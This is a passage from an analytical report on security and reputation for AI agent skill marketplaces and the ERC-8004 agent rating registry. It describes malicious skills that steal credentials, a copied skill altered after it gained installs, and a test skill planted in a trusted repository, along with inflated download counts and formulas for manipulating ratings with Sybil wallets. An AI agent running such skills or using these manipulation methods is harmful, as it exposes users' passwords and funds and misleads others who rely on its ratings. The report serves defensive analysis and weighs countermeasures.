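| Stars | Clicks of approval, which on skills.sh apply to a whole GitHub repository (a project's shared folder) | Which of the repository's skills people liked |
| Publisher | The name of an account or organisation | Who controls it and what they intend |
| Scan result | A program's verdict on one version on one date | Later changes |
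| Risk level (ClawHub) | How much power the skill has when used as intended | Whether the author will abuse that power |

An install count is even weaker evidence than a Beta score, which falls when users complain. The count only goes up, and a victim adds as much to it as a satisfied user. It also affects which skills people see, since Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* found that ClawHub ranked skills with more downloads higher in its search results.

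The count was also easy to raise. The security researcher O'Reilly told The Stack that he had been able to push a test skill above 4,000 downloads because the site didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person. Within eight hours, 16 developers in seven countries had run the skill. In March 2026, Silverfort found another flaw that let anyone move a skill to first place. Rankiteo's *OpenClaw* reports that OpenClaw fixed this flaw within 24 hours. It also reports that agents asked to find the "best" tool had followed the manipulated ranking, so fake downloads could lead to real ones.

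A publisher's name may also be weak evidence of who published a plugin. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* describes uneven checks on who may publish under an organisation's name, although the security firm that reported the problem found no malicious code in the plugins it reviewed.

Scanners can disagree about the same skill. On 23 April 2026, one scanner rated a skill "safe" (skills.sh, *Security Audit*, 2026), and two minutes later another rated it suspicious (skills.sh, *stitch*, 2026). Such disagreement is common. CraftedSignal (2026) reports that the share of skills failing a scan ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner.

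### ClawHub: 335 skills from one campaign

In early February 2026, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent did much of the checking, and a researcher validated each finding. Koi says 335 of the malicious skills appear to come from a single campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

Publishing required only a GitHub account at least a week old, but this didn't limit how many skills one account could publish. The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation and covered popular subjects, including 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube tools. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. Many were near copies with random letters at the end of their names, so a user searching for a common tool could find several harmful skills at once. Planted texts crowded out genuine ones in the same way in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

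Koi's count is about 12% of the skills in the marketplace, but nearly all of them came from one large campaign, so the figure doesn't measure the share of publishers who were criminals. Outside that campaign, only six of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.2%. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so the share was below 8%.

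In the same week as Koi's first report, Snyk (2026), another security company, confirmed that 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%) were malicious. The two firms may have sampled different skills or defined "malicious" differently. Both sell security products, and Koi used its report to introduce a scanner called Clawdex. However, Koi also published the names of all 341 skills, so other researchers could check its work.

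Removing a skill didn't stop its author for long. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a harmful skill with 7,743 downloads that ClawHub removed on 3 February. Snyk found the attacker active again later that day. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) reports that the skill's replacement gained nearly 100 installs under a new name. This whitewashing was easy because a new listing didn't need a good record to attract users.

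### skills.sh: a harmless copy that changed

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a family of skills that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The attacker built a track record before abusing it. They copied the genuine project on 2 July 2026 and published it under a similar organisation name.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still harmless, and one shows 2,264 installs |
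| 11 July | The attacker makes the skills harmful; they are eighth on the list of trending skills |
| 2 August | The family's counters pass 1.7 million installs in total; Vercel and GitHub remove it |

The skills kept their names, listings and install counts when their contents changed. The first weakness of popularity as a sign of trust is that a new version keeps the record of the old one. The attack is an easier form of the traitor's strategy, because the attacker copied somebody else's work and waited six days instead of writing good tips for months.

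The 1.7 million installs overstate the number of victims. Zenity stresses that the counters don't identify unique users, and that the total combines skills from one repository that refer to one another. Several of the skills had counts near 300,000. If everyone had installed six skills together, the total would represent about 280,000 installations of the set, some of them repeats. Zenity also doesn't establish how many installs were genuine. One copy had 2,264 installs three days after its creation, a count that may well have been artificially inflated.

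Most of the installs came after the change. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installs for six of the skills. Even if those all came in one day, and each of the previous six days had matched that total, the family would have had only about 326,000 installs by then, less than a fifth of the final count. The harmless period mattered mainly because it helped the skills reach the list where other people found them.

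The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the changed skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. This comparison suggests that public registries can catch such attacks much faster when outside researchers watch every new release. Zenity's parent company sells protection for AI agents, however, and so benefits from alarming findings.

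### AIR's test: one skill in a collection with 36,000 stars

AIR, a security start-up, set out to show that users put too much faith in stars and scan results. The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that AIR wrote a skill for designing web pages and proposed adding it to a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. It was accepted after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. After people had installed it, AIR changed outside material that the skill relied on. The test collected only the user's email address, and AIR says the test reached about 26,000 agents.

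On 7 July, the skills.sh listing *brand-landingpage* (2026) displayed 37,600 stars next to the test skill. About 36,000 of them (96%) were older than the skill, so the people who gave them were approving of the collection and couldn't have been judging the skill.

A collection's reputation is a misleading guide to a single skill, even when the collection deserves it, because an attacker steers users to the bad skill. If 155 of 156 skills are good, a user who picks one at random has a 99.4% chance of getting a good one, but everyone who followed AIR's advertisement arrived at the one skill that AIR had planted.

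In May 2026, an almost identical skill in a repository with two stars had 64 installs on skills.sh (2026). AIR's version had 25,400 by 17 May, according to an aggregator's copy of *brand-landingpage*. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much the setting helped, but it can't separate the effect of the stars from that of the advertisement.

AIR's figure of 26,000 deserves some doubt. The firm says it counted the agents that sent back an email address, but its total is very close to the displayed number of installs. That would be surprising if the install counter included repeated or abandoned installs, as such counters usually do. Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure. The Hacker News also notes that AIR's write-up ended by promoting its own managed skill marketplace, and SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026) describes the company's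 formal launch that September. The test still shows that a stranger's skill could enter a trusted collection and appear with all the collection's stars, however many agents it reached.

Harmless mistakes spread through collections too. Aikido, another security vendor, found 237 repositories containing an instruction to use a software package that didn't exist, and traced them all back to the same collection that accepted AIR's skill. Most were direct copies. An agent that saw the instruction in many places might have mistaken the repetition for agreement between independent authors.

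### What the platforms changed

ClawHub first added a way for users to report skills, and hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This can work faster than staff review, but one person with four accounts could hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

OpenClaw then began scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware detectors. It said it would automatically approve skills rated "benign", add a warning to "suspicious" ones, and block downloads of "malicious" ones. It later added its own scanner, ClawScan, which examines a skill's instructions and files without running them. OpenClaw warns users that a pass "does not replace your own judgment".

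These measures helped, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts. We can't tell from these five how many others remained, and Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products.

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* now forbids raising download counts through fake accounts, automation or paid engagement, and changing accounts to avoid a ban. These rules give ClawHub grounds to act when it detects manipulation, but a download still doesn't show that a skill worked. A renamed skill also keeps its existing statistics, which helps both honest authors and anyone who wants to reuse an old record.

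Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the imitation skills on skills.sh and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. AIR's test skill remained available much longer. Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) page still listed it, with 30,624 installs, on 29 July, weeks after the test became public.

### Would pinning, review or signatures have worked?

Three common remedies try to keep a harmful version from reaching the agent. None would have worked in all three cases.

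| Remedy | ClawHub campaign | Changed copies on skills.sh | AIR's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | No, since Koi found no earlier harmless version | Only for people who installed before 11 July | Only if the pin covered the outside material |
| Fresh review after each change | No, these skills needed a review before their first release | Yes, if the reviewer recognised the change | Only if the review covered the outside material |
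| Signed publisher | Might have linked the skills to one publisher | Yes, if users could tell which signature was Paperclip's | No, because the repository had accepted the skill |

Pinning means an agent keeps using the exact version its owner approved. The safest way to pin a skill is to store a hash, a short code computed from the skill's files that changes if any of them changes. The agent refuses to run files with a different hash until someone approves them. This prevents a new version from inheriting the old one's permissions, but someone who installed a Paperclip imitation on 12 July would have pinned the harmful version. Pinning also delays security fixes and corrections to outdated advice.

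Pinning a skill's own files doesn't cover web pages or software that the skill fetches later. Anthropic's documentation warns about this, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. The problem may be common. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of AIR's investors, reports that 925 public skills depended on abandoned links. A safer skill would include everything it needs, so that one hash covers it all.

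Reviewing skills again after every change is hard to do at scale. Suppose that 1% of a million skills change each day and that ten of these 10,000 changes are harmful. A scanner that catches 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would produce nine correct alarms and about 500 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking the alarms would take 85 hours of human work a day. A marketplace could manage this work more easily by prioritising popular skills and changes that request new permissions, but one line of text can make a skill harmful without new permissions.

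A simpler step is to give each version its own record. Under the Beta score, an update to a skill that had reached 0.99 would start again at 0.5 until users tried it, so honest authors who publish every week would never build much of a record. The marketplace could show both records, "0.99 for earlier versions" and "no reports on this one", and let cautious agents wait a few days before updating. Waiting works only if somebody else tests the new version first, because if every agent waited a week, the reports would also arrive a week later.

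A signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a file. Signatures would have helped with the Paperclip imitations if skills.sh had known the genuine project's key and shown that the copies lacked its signature. But anyone can create a key, so a signature from an unknown publisher shows only that the same publisher released the earlier versions. Signatures also don't help when a trusted publisher accepts a stranger's work without examining it closely, so a collection should show who wrote each skill and who reviewed it.

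### Isolation and recall

Isolation limits what a harmful skill can reach once it runs. The owner might run the agent on a separate machine that stores no passwords and can contact only a few approved sites. A web-design skill such as AIR's does not need company email or customer files, so its users would lose little by isolating it.

The boundary has to surround the whole agent, because if only the skill's code is isolated, its written instructions can still lead the agent to misuse permissions outside the boundary. Isolation is also less useful when the task requires sensitive access. An agent that fetches invoices needs a way to log in to the supplier's site, and a harmful invoice skill would receive the same access. The owner can limit the damage by giving the agent an account that can read invoices but cannot make payments.

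Recall deals with copies that are already installed. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains how ClawHub can hide a listing or block new installs, but describes no way to disable a copy on a user's machine. The same gap appeared on skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still had to remove the imitation skills by hand. Many of those users probably never learned that they needed to remove them.

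A marketplace could publish a signed list of the hashes of harmful skill versions. Each agent would download the whole list every day and disable any skill on it. The marketplace wouldn't need to know who had installed what, which avoids the privacy problem of notifying each agent separately. AIR sells a central control that can revoke a skill across a company's agents, and Koi's Clawdex checks installed skills against Koi's database. But Clawdex is itself a skill, and Koi later found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub, so users need a reliable way to recognise the real Clawdex.

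Whoever controls the recall list has a great deal of power. If four user reports were enough to trigger a recall as well as hide a listing, an attacker with four accounts could disable an honest skill on thousands of machines. A recall should therefore require a human decision and disable the skill without deleting it, so that the owner can restore it if the recall was a mistake.

Even a perfect recall can't protect secrets that a skill has already stolen. Zenity advises anyone whose machine ran the harmful code to treat the agent and the machine as compromised, which in practice means replacing every password and key the agent could reach. Copies of the instructions may also survive in other repositories. A list of hashes would miss any copy altered by even one character, so the marketplace would have to search for near copies and add each one's hash to the list.

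## ERC-8004: an open reputation registry measured

ERC-8004 is a standard for registries that no company runs, unlike ClawHub and skills.sh, whose companies could delete a harmful skill and ban its author. The registries are smart contracts (programs stored on a public blockchain), and anyone with a little cryptocurrency can list or rate an agent. Every rating is public, so outsiders can measure how well a registry works. Xihan Xiong and colleagues did this for the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, first posted in June 2026.

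### Three registries and one rule

ERC-8004 has separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. In the identity registry, each agent is a numbered token that points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other agents can reach it. The owner can transfer the token, and ratings are tied to its number, so whoever buys an agent also gets its ratings.

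The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains the agent's number, the address of the reviewer's wallet (an account controlled by a cryptographic key), a value, and up to two tags that describe what the value measures. It can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof that the reviewer paid. The reviewer can revoke a record, and anyone can attach a response to it, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.

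The validation registry is meant for stronger evidence. An agent could supply a cryptographic proof, or it could ask someone to repeat its work and risk losing a deposit if they misreport the result. Xiong and colleagues found no live version of this registry during their study.

The contract bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. It checks this by comparing wallet addresses, so an owner can open a second wallet, send it a few cents and rate the agent from there.

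Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an early revision of the standard, warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents and that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to them. The standard aims only to make feedback public in a common format, and its designers expected others to build reputation systems for reviewers on top of it. In the deployed version, a program must name the reviewers to include when it requests an average from the contract. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, passes this requirement on to programmers. But the contract can also supply the full list of an agent's reviewers, so a careless programmer could send that list back and get an unfiltered average.

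Leaving the scoring to readers lets those with different needs weigh the same feedback differently, and none of them has to accept somebody else's seeds. However, the design depends on good filters and on records that contain enough information for those filters to use.

### Two safeguards that later versions dropped

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. The early revision quoted above kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising agents' payments, the contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In the deployed version, a reviewer needs no permission and can submit any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

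Authorisation wouldn't have stopped owners from promoting their own agents, because they could have authorised their own Sybils. It would also have let an agent avoid bad reviews by refusing to authorise customers who seemed likely to complain. But it would have made slander harder, since a rival would first have had to get the agent to accept a task.

The wider range of values lets developers record response times or revenue as well as opinions. It also lets a single rating move an agent's average to almost any value.

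### Who is in the registry

The study covers the period from the contracts' launch to 13 May 2026. By then the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
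| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median fee to submit one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that declared a service. The study's classification did not require the service to work, so fewer agents may answer requests, although the abstract describes these services as live. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no registration file. Most of those on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but many files were copies. The same description of a trading agent was used for 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain.

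On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents (41%) also had no registration file at the end of the study, so the registry gave no way to reach them. It is hard to see how thousands of such agents could have earned genuine reviews, although some customers may have found them elsewhere.

### What a trustworthy score needs

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it:

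- commensurability: all the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale;
- robustness: a hostile minority can't move the score wherever it likes;
- groundedness: each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify;
- economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than an attacker can gain from it.

The plain average of all feedback in the registry fails every one of them. The most obvious problem is that the feedback mixes different scales. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures. Even ratings with the same tag may use different scales. On Ethereum, the tag "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of its values were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent with one perfect review on each scale would average 52.5.

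To deal with this, one website for browsing the registry counts only values between 0 and 100 whose main tag is on a list of tags that look like scores (Quicknode, 2026). This filter removes the revenue figures, but a rating of 5 out of 5 could still count as 5 out of 100.

The registry also contains almost no grounded feedback, meaning feedback tied to evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. On each chain, at least 98.7% of records had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Ethereum, the share was 95.4% among records whose linked file the researchers could read.

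Reviewers may have used an agent without attaching proof, so the researchers also checked payments on Base. They looked for transfers of USDC, a digital dollar, in the form used by x402, a protocol agents use to pay for individual requests. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent such a transfer, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback.

The paper treats this as a generous test, because a reviewer passes even if the payment went to a different agent from the one they rated. But the test is also too strict, because someone who used a free service or paid from a second wallet would fail it despite a real interaction. Matching payments to ratings directly would be better, but several agents may share one wallet, and some payments go through an escrow service, which holds the money until the work is done. Of the 669 feedback records on Base that cited an identifiable x402 payment, 668 cited a payment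 to the same escrow contract.

### How to set an average with one rating

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants the average to be τ. The existing ratings add up to nm. If the attacker adds one rating v, there are n + 1 ratings, and the new average is

(nm + v) / (n + 1) = τ, which gives v = (n + 1)τ − nm

For an agent with 20 ratings averaging 70, a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 70 = 490 raises the average to 90. A single rating can also lower an average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. A long record gives no protection because the attacker can submit a larger number.

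If the registry capped ratings at 100, the attacker would need several. Adding k perfect ratings changes the average to

(nm + 100k) / (n + k) = τ, which gives k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

The attacker rounds k up to a whole number. In the example, k is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. At Base's median fee of $0.0027, the 40 ratings cost about $0.11. Most agents have so few ratings that raising their scores would take less effort. On all three chains, the median agent needed only one more rating to reach 90.

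High scores are also easier to lower than to build. If the lowest permitted rating is 0, lowering the average of n ratings from m to τ takes n(m − τ) / τ ratings of 0. For an agent with 20 ratings averaging 95, reaching 90 takes 1.1 such ratings, so two would push the average below 90.

### Why a median helps, and how Sybils defeat it

Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can push a result to any value. One unbounded rating can do this to an average, so the average's breakdown point falls towards zero as an agent gathers more ratings. The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, has a breakdown point of about one half. Adding a single rating of 490, or of a trillion, moves the median no further than the next honest rating.

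Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. Both work well against a few extreme values, but neither accounts for whether the reviewers are independent, so an attacker can create enough fake reviewers to form a majority. If there are 20 honest ratings, adding 21 perfect ones makes the median 100, whatever the honest ratings are.

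| Scoring rule, starting from 20 ratings averaging 70 | False ratings needed to reach 90 | Fees on Base |
|---|---|---|
| Average, unlimited values | 1 | $0.003 |
| Average, values from 0 to 100 | 40 | $0.11 |
| Median | At most 21 | $0.06 |

When ratings are capped, raising a score to 90 takes fewer false ratings under the median than under the average. But the median protects high scores better. If all 20 honest ratings are 95, two zeros leave the median unchanged, and an attacker needs 20 zeros to bring it below 90.

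The fees in the table apply if one wallet can rate an agent repeatedly, which the deployed contract allows. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. If each wallet counted only once, an attacker would have to open and fund a new wallet for every rating, but the total cost on Base would probably still be small.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost with the money that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment that the researchers could assign to them, the median was $0.70, which is 259 times the fee for one rating, and the mean was $16.74. This shows how cheap manipulation is, but also how little a typical agent in the registry had earned. Past earnings can understate the danger, because an agent that asks for its customers' passwords may be able to steal thousands of dollars even if it has earned nothing so far.

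### Following the money to find Sybils

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for submitting feedback, so someone usually has to send it some. The researchers call the first sender the wallet's first funder. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group, with A as its root. The researchers also link groups across the three chains if they have the same root. They flag reviewers who share a root as likely Sybils.

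| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in the other affected agents' scores after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Removing the flagged feedback leaves most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base without any score. On Ethereum, most agents keep their ratings, but the affected scores fall by a median of 11 points. The paper's main text gives a second set of results, in which the shares of agents left without feedback are similar (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). However, the median score on Base rises by 9.0 points after removal in that set instead of 0.2, so the size of the change on Base is uncertain.

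The behaviour of some of the groups is very hard to explain as ordinary customer activity. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets linked by one funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all feedback on that chain. Nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70. On their busiest day, they submitted 6,295 records, about one every 14 seconds.

On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

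Coordinated ratings can have explanations other than an attack. A company that tests agents automatically might spread the work across 20 wallets, and a rating of 70 is an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. Other wallets may exist to collect rewards, since cryptocurrency projects often give tokens to active users. The motive hardly matters to someone reading the scores, because the ratings aren't independent in any of these cases.

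### Could an exchange look like an attacker?

People often buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new wallet. The exchange typically sends many customers' withdrawals from one large wallet, which becomes the first funder of all their new wallets. Two strangers who use the same exchange and each review one agent would therefore look like Sybils.

The study excludes smart contracts as funders because they may be shared infrastructure. But it still counts ordinary wallets, which exchanges generally use to pay withdrawals, and the paper describes no step to remove exchange wallets. Unrelated customers of the same exchange can therefore be grouped together. Tracing funders back to a common root makes this worse, because if someone withdraws money from an exchange and uses it to set up a friend's wallet, the friend also joins the exchange's group.

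Services that help people get started could cause the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. They rightly point out that a platform can register many agents without operating them. If such a platform also sent each new customer a little currency for fees, the funding rule would treat them all as one principal. Ethereum encourages applications to cover reviewers' fees, although some ways of doing so don't involve funding the reviewer's wallet.

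The Ethereum results look the most vulnerable to this error. The flagged reviewers wrote about 2.8 records each, while the others wrote about 11. One-time Sybils would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary customers who bought currency on an exchange and left a review or two. The flagged feedback was also concentrated on agents with a valid file and a declared service, where it made up 61% of all feedback. The paper takes this as a sign that attackers choose promising agents, but genuine customers would choose them too.

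On Base, the rule flagged 92.6% of the 770 records with a payment proof, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless, because reviewers can write anything in that field and the contract doesn't check it. However, 669 of these records cited a real payment. Reviewers could have copied somebody else's payment or paid their own agents. Or the rule may have flagged many real customers, perhaps because one platform set up their wallets. These results can't show which explanation is right.

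The rule also misses some Sybils. Because it ignores smart contracts, it wouldn't by itself have linked the 80 wallets on Base, which are among the paper's clearest examples. The researchers found them separately, by tracing each contract payment to the person who triggered it. An attacker can also evade the rule by funding each wallet from a different source.

A simple check is to count the wallets each funder has ever funded. An exchange may have funded millions, while a person promoting one agent may have funded a few dozen. The researchers could then remove known exchanges and large onboarding services and report how far the three percentages fall.

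On BNB Smart Chain, the main finding would probably still hold, because most of the feedback came from those 20 wallets with nearly identical behaviour. On Base, the thousands of ratings for agents with no registration file also suggest that much of the feedback is automated, even if 90.6% overstates the share of Sybil reviewers. The 73.5% figure for Ethereum needs the most caution.

### What the study recommends

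Xiong and colleagues suggest changes to the next version of the standard. Some of these changes already exist in separate products, but those protect only the people who use them. For example, one modified version of the contract limits feedback to values from 0 to 100, and a service called Helixa computes its own score instead of using the registry's average.

| Recommendation | What it would improve | What it would leave open |
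|---|---|---|
| Define a test for whether an agent is live, and hide the rest from search | Removes empty registrations from results | Harmful agents can also be live |
| Give each tag a unit and a range, with one standard tag for overall ratings | Makes ratings comparable and blocks absurd values | False ratings within the range |
| Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence | Stops one rating or one wallet from deciding the score | Many wallets with one owner |
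| Tie each rating to a payment or a confirmed task | Makes it harder to invent customers | Owners who pay their own agents |
| Make influence cost more when more money is at stake | Makes large manipulations more expensive | Honest reviewers may have to pay too |
| Provide a standard Sybil filter, with caps for each funder or linked group | Protects readers who build no filter of their own | Funding is a poor guide to who owns a wallet |
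| Let ratings move between blockchains only after each chain's scores are reliable | Keeps cheap manipulation on one chain from spreading | Ratings stay separate for now |

The changes to tags, ranges and the averaging rule seem easy to justify, because they stop the cheapest attacks and require little from honest reviewers. Grounded feedback is more important but harder to get right. The contract would have to check that a payment from the reviewer reached the rated agent before the review. If evidence can't be compulsory at first, the paper suggests showing how many ratings have it and how many don't, so that readers can filter them.

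Even a genuine payment may mean little if the same person controls both wallets. An attacker could send $1 from a Sybil to their own agent, leave a perfect rating, pass the dollar to the next Sybil and repeat this 40 times. If the system charges no commission, this costs the attacker only the transaction fees. Anduin, which computes ratings from past payments, is meant to counter this by analysing how money flows between buyers and sellers.

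Tying influence to stakes, as recommended, would make such tricks more expensive. A reviewer could put up a deposit and lose it after a successful dispute, or a rating could count for more when the customer had paid more. The second option would give large customers more say than small ones, which makes sense for some services but could drown out complaints from people who paid $2 and got nothing.

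### A limit for each principal

A cap on each principal's influence directly targets the Sybil problem. In the earlier example, the attacker added 40 perfect ratings to 20 honest ones averaging 70. If the marketplace knew that one person had written all 40 and counted them as one rating, the average would rise only to 1,500/21, or 71.4.

The registry records wallets, not the people or organisations that control them. Capping the votes from wallets with the same first funder would work against the clumsy groups that the study found, but it could also reduce 500 unrelated customers of one exchange to a single vote. If the marketplace exempted known exchanges, attackers would fund each new wallet with a withdrawal from one. If each withdrawal cost $0.50, funding 40 wallets would cost only $20.

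A softer cap might do less damage when the grouping is wrong. The marketplace could give a group of g wallets the combined weight of √g ratings. Forty Sybils would count as about 6.3 ratings and raise the average to 77, while 500 exchange customers would still count as 22. To get the full effect of 40 ratings, the attacker would need 1,600 wallets. Their ratings would cost only $4.32 in fees on Base, so the cap works better when new wallets are expensive. Proof of personhood would identify principals more directly, though people can rent out that credential too.

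### Moving reputation, and what happens to old ratings

The warning about moving ratings between chains follows from the difference in fees, since a rating on Ethereum costs about 20 times as much as one on Base. If Ethereum treated scores from Base as equal to its own, attackers would manufacture them on Base and import them. At present, agents registered on several chains show no significant correlation between their scores on different chains.

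Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind ERC-8004 and revised the paper after the team commented. The version of 20 October 2026 still makes its recommendations for a future revision of the standard. *AgentValve*, also from October, calls ERC-8004 a proposed standard and relies on the same findings about cheap manipulation.

A revised standard would also need a rule for the feedback already in the registry. Only the reviewer who submitted a record can revoke it, and the owner of a Sybil has no reason to. The new version could ignore all the old ratings, in which case honest agents would lose theirs too, or import only those backed by a verifiable payment. In the data to May 2026, fewer than 800 of the 155,300 records would pass that payment test.

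## Anduin: ratings drawn from payments already made

Hardly any reviews in the ERC-8004 registry include proof that the reviewer paid for anything. In November 2026, Ramji and colleagues at Circle Research proposed Anduin, a system that rates service providers from payments that agents have already made on public blockchains, so nobody has to write a review, lock up a deposit or prove an identity. Circle issues USDC, which agents use for most x402 payments, so it stands to gain if those payments become more useful.

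### From a familiar provider to a stranger

Anduin calculates separate provider ratings for each buyer. A buyer trusts an unfamiliar provider to the extent that payments connect it to providers the buyer already pays.

The payment graph has a point for every buyer and every provider. A line connects a buyer to a provider if the buyer has paid that provider in the last 90 days, and the line's weight is normally the total amount paid. A wallet that both buys and sells has two points, one for each role.

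Suppose the agent in the invoice example needs a translation service. It has paid $4 to a service that reads scanned documents. Two other agents have paid the same scanning service, and both have also paid a translation service that the invoice agent has never used. Anduin connects them by a route with three steps:

buyer → known provider → co-user → candidate

A co-user is another buyer that has paid at least one of the same providers. If no co-user has paid a candidate, the candidate gets no rating.

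| Payer | Paid to the scanning service | Paid to the translation service |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | $4 | – |
| Co-user A | $8 | $8 |
| Co-user B | $1 | $1 |

Anduin's strictest rule scores the translation service by maximum flow, treating each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The pipes from the scanning service through A and B to the translation service can carry 9 units in total, but only 4 units can enter from the invoice agent, so the score is 4.

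A cut is a set of pipes whose removal would separate the buyer from the candidate. Everything that flows between them must cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the width of the narrowest one. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow always equals that width. Here the narrowest cut is the invoice agent's single $4 pipe.

### Why self-payments don't help

Suppose a thief opens a rival translation service and has a Sybil pay it $1,000, which costs the thief only the transaction fees. If the Sybil has never paid the scanning service, no route connects the invoice agent to the rival, so the rival gets no rating.

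The thief can create a route by having the Sybil pay the scanning service 50 cents. The rival's score is then 0.5, because the pipe from the scanning service to the Sybil is only that wide. If the Sybil pays the scanning service $100, the score rises to 4 and stops there, because the invoice agent's own pipe is still 4 wide. The rival's score therefore has two limits:

score ≤ what the buyer has paid its known providers

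score ≤ what the attacker has paid those same providers

Ramji and colleagues prove that both limits hold however many Sybils the attacker creates.

The proof treats the attacker's payments as lost, but the attacker gets $100 worth of scanning for its money. If it needs scanned documents or can resell them, the attack costs less than $100.

### Two rules that rank better

Bazaar, an earlier system for online marketplaces, used maximum flow for a simpler purpose. Before each purchase, the site computed the maximum flow between the buyer and the seller, and flagged the sale as fraudulent if the flow was smaller than the price (Mislove, 2011). This check gives a yes-or-no answer, but a buyer choosing among hundreds of providers needs a ranking. In the example, a translation service with 500 paying co-users would score 4, the same as one with two. In Anduin's test, maximum flow produced ties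 for 78% of buyers.

Ramji and colleagues therefore relax the rule in two ways. Summed flow treats the buyer's whole $4 as available to each co-user separately. Co-user A contributes 4, the smallest of 4, 8 and 8, and co-user B contributes 1, so the translation service scores 5. If a buyer and a co-user share several known providers, the rule first adds up the smaller of their two payments at each one. That total doesn't depend on the candidate, so the system can calculate it once and reuse it.

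Amplified flow multiplies the buyer's payment by the number of co-users who link the known provider to the candidate, then computes the maximum flow. With two co-users, the buyer's $4 payment becomes a capacity of 8. Co-user A can now use more than an equal share of that capacity, and the score is 8.

Under both rules, a candidate scores higher if it has several paying customers, which breaks many of the ties. But the buyer's own spending no longer limits the score, so an attacker with enough Sybils can push it as high as it likes. Each extra point still costs the attacker at least a dollar, paid to a known provider.

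| Rule | Honest service's score | What the thief must pay the scanning service |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | 4 | $4 for a tie, and it can't go higher |
| Summed flow | 5 | Just over $5, through at least two Sybils |
| Amplified flow | 8 | Just over $8, through at least three Sybils |

In this example, the amplified rule costs twice as much to attack as maximum flow, even though its guarantee is weaker. The proof bounds how much score a dollar can buy, but the cost of reaching first place also depends on the honest competitors' scores.

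### The test on 66 million payments

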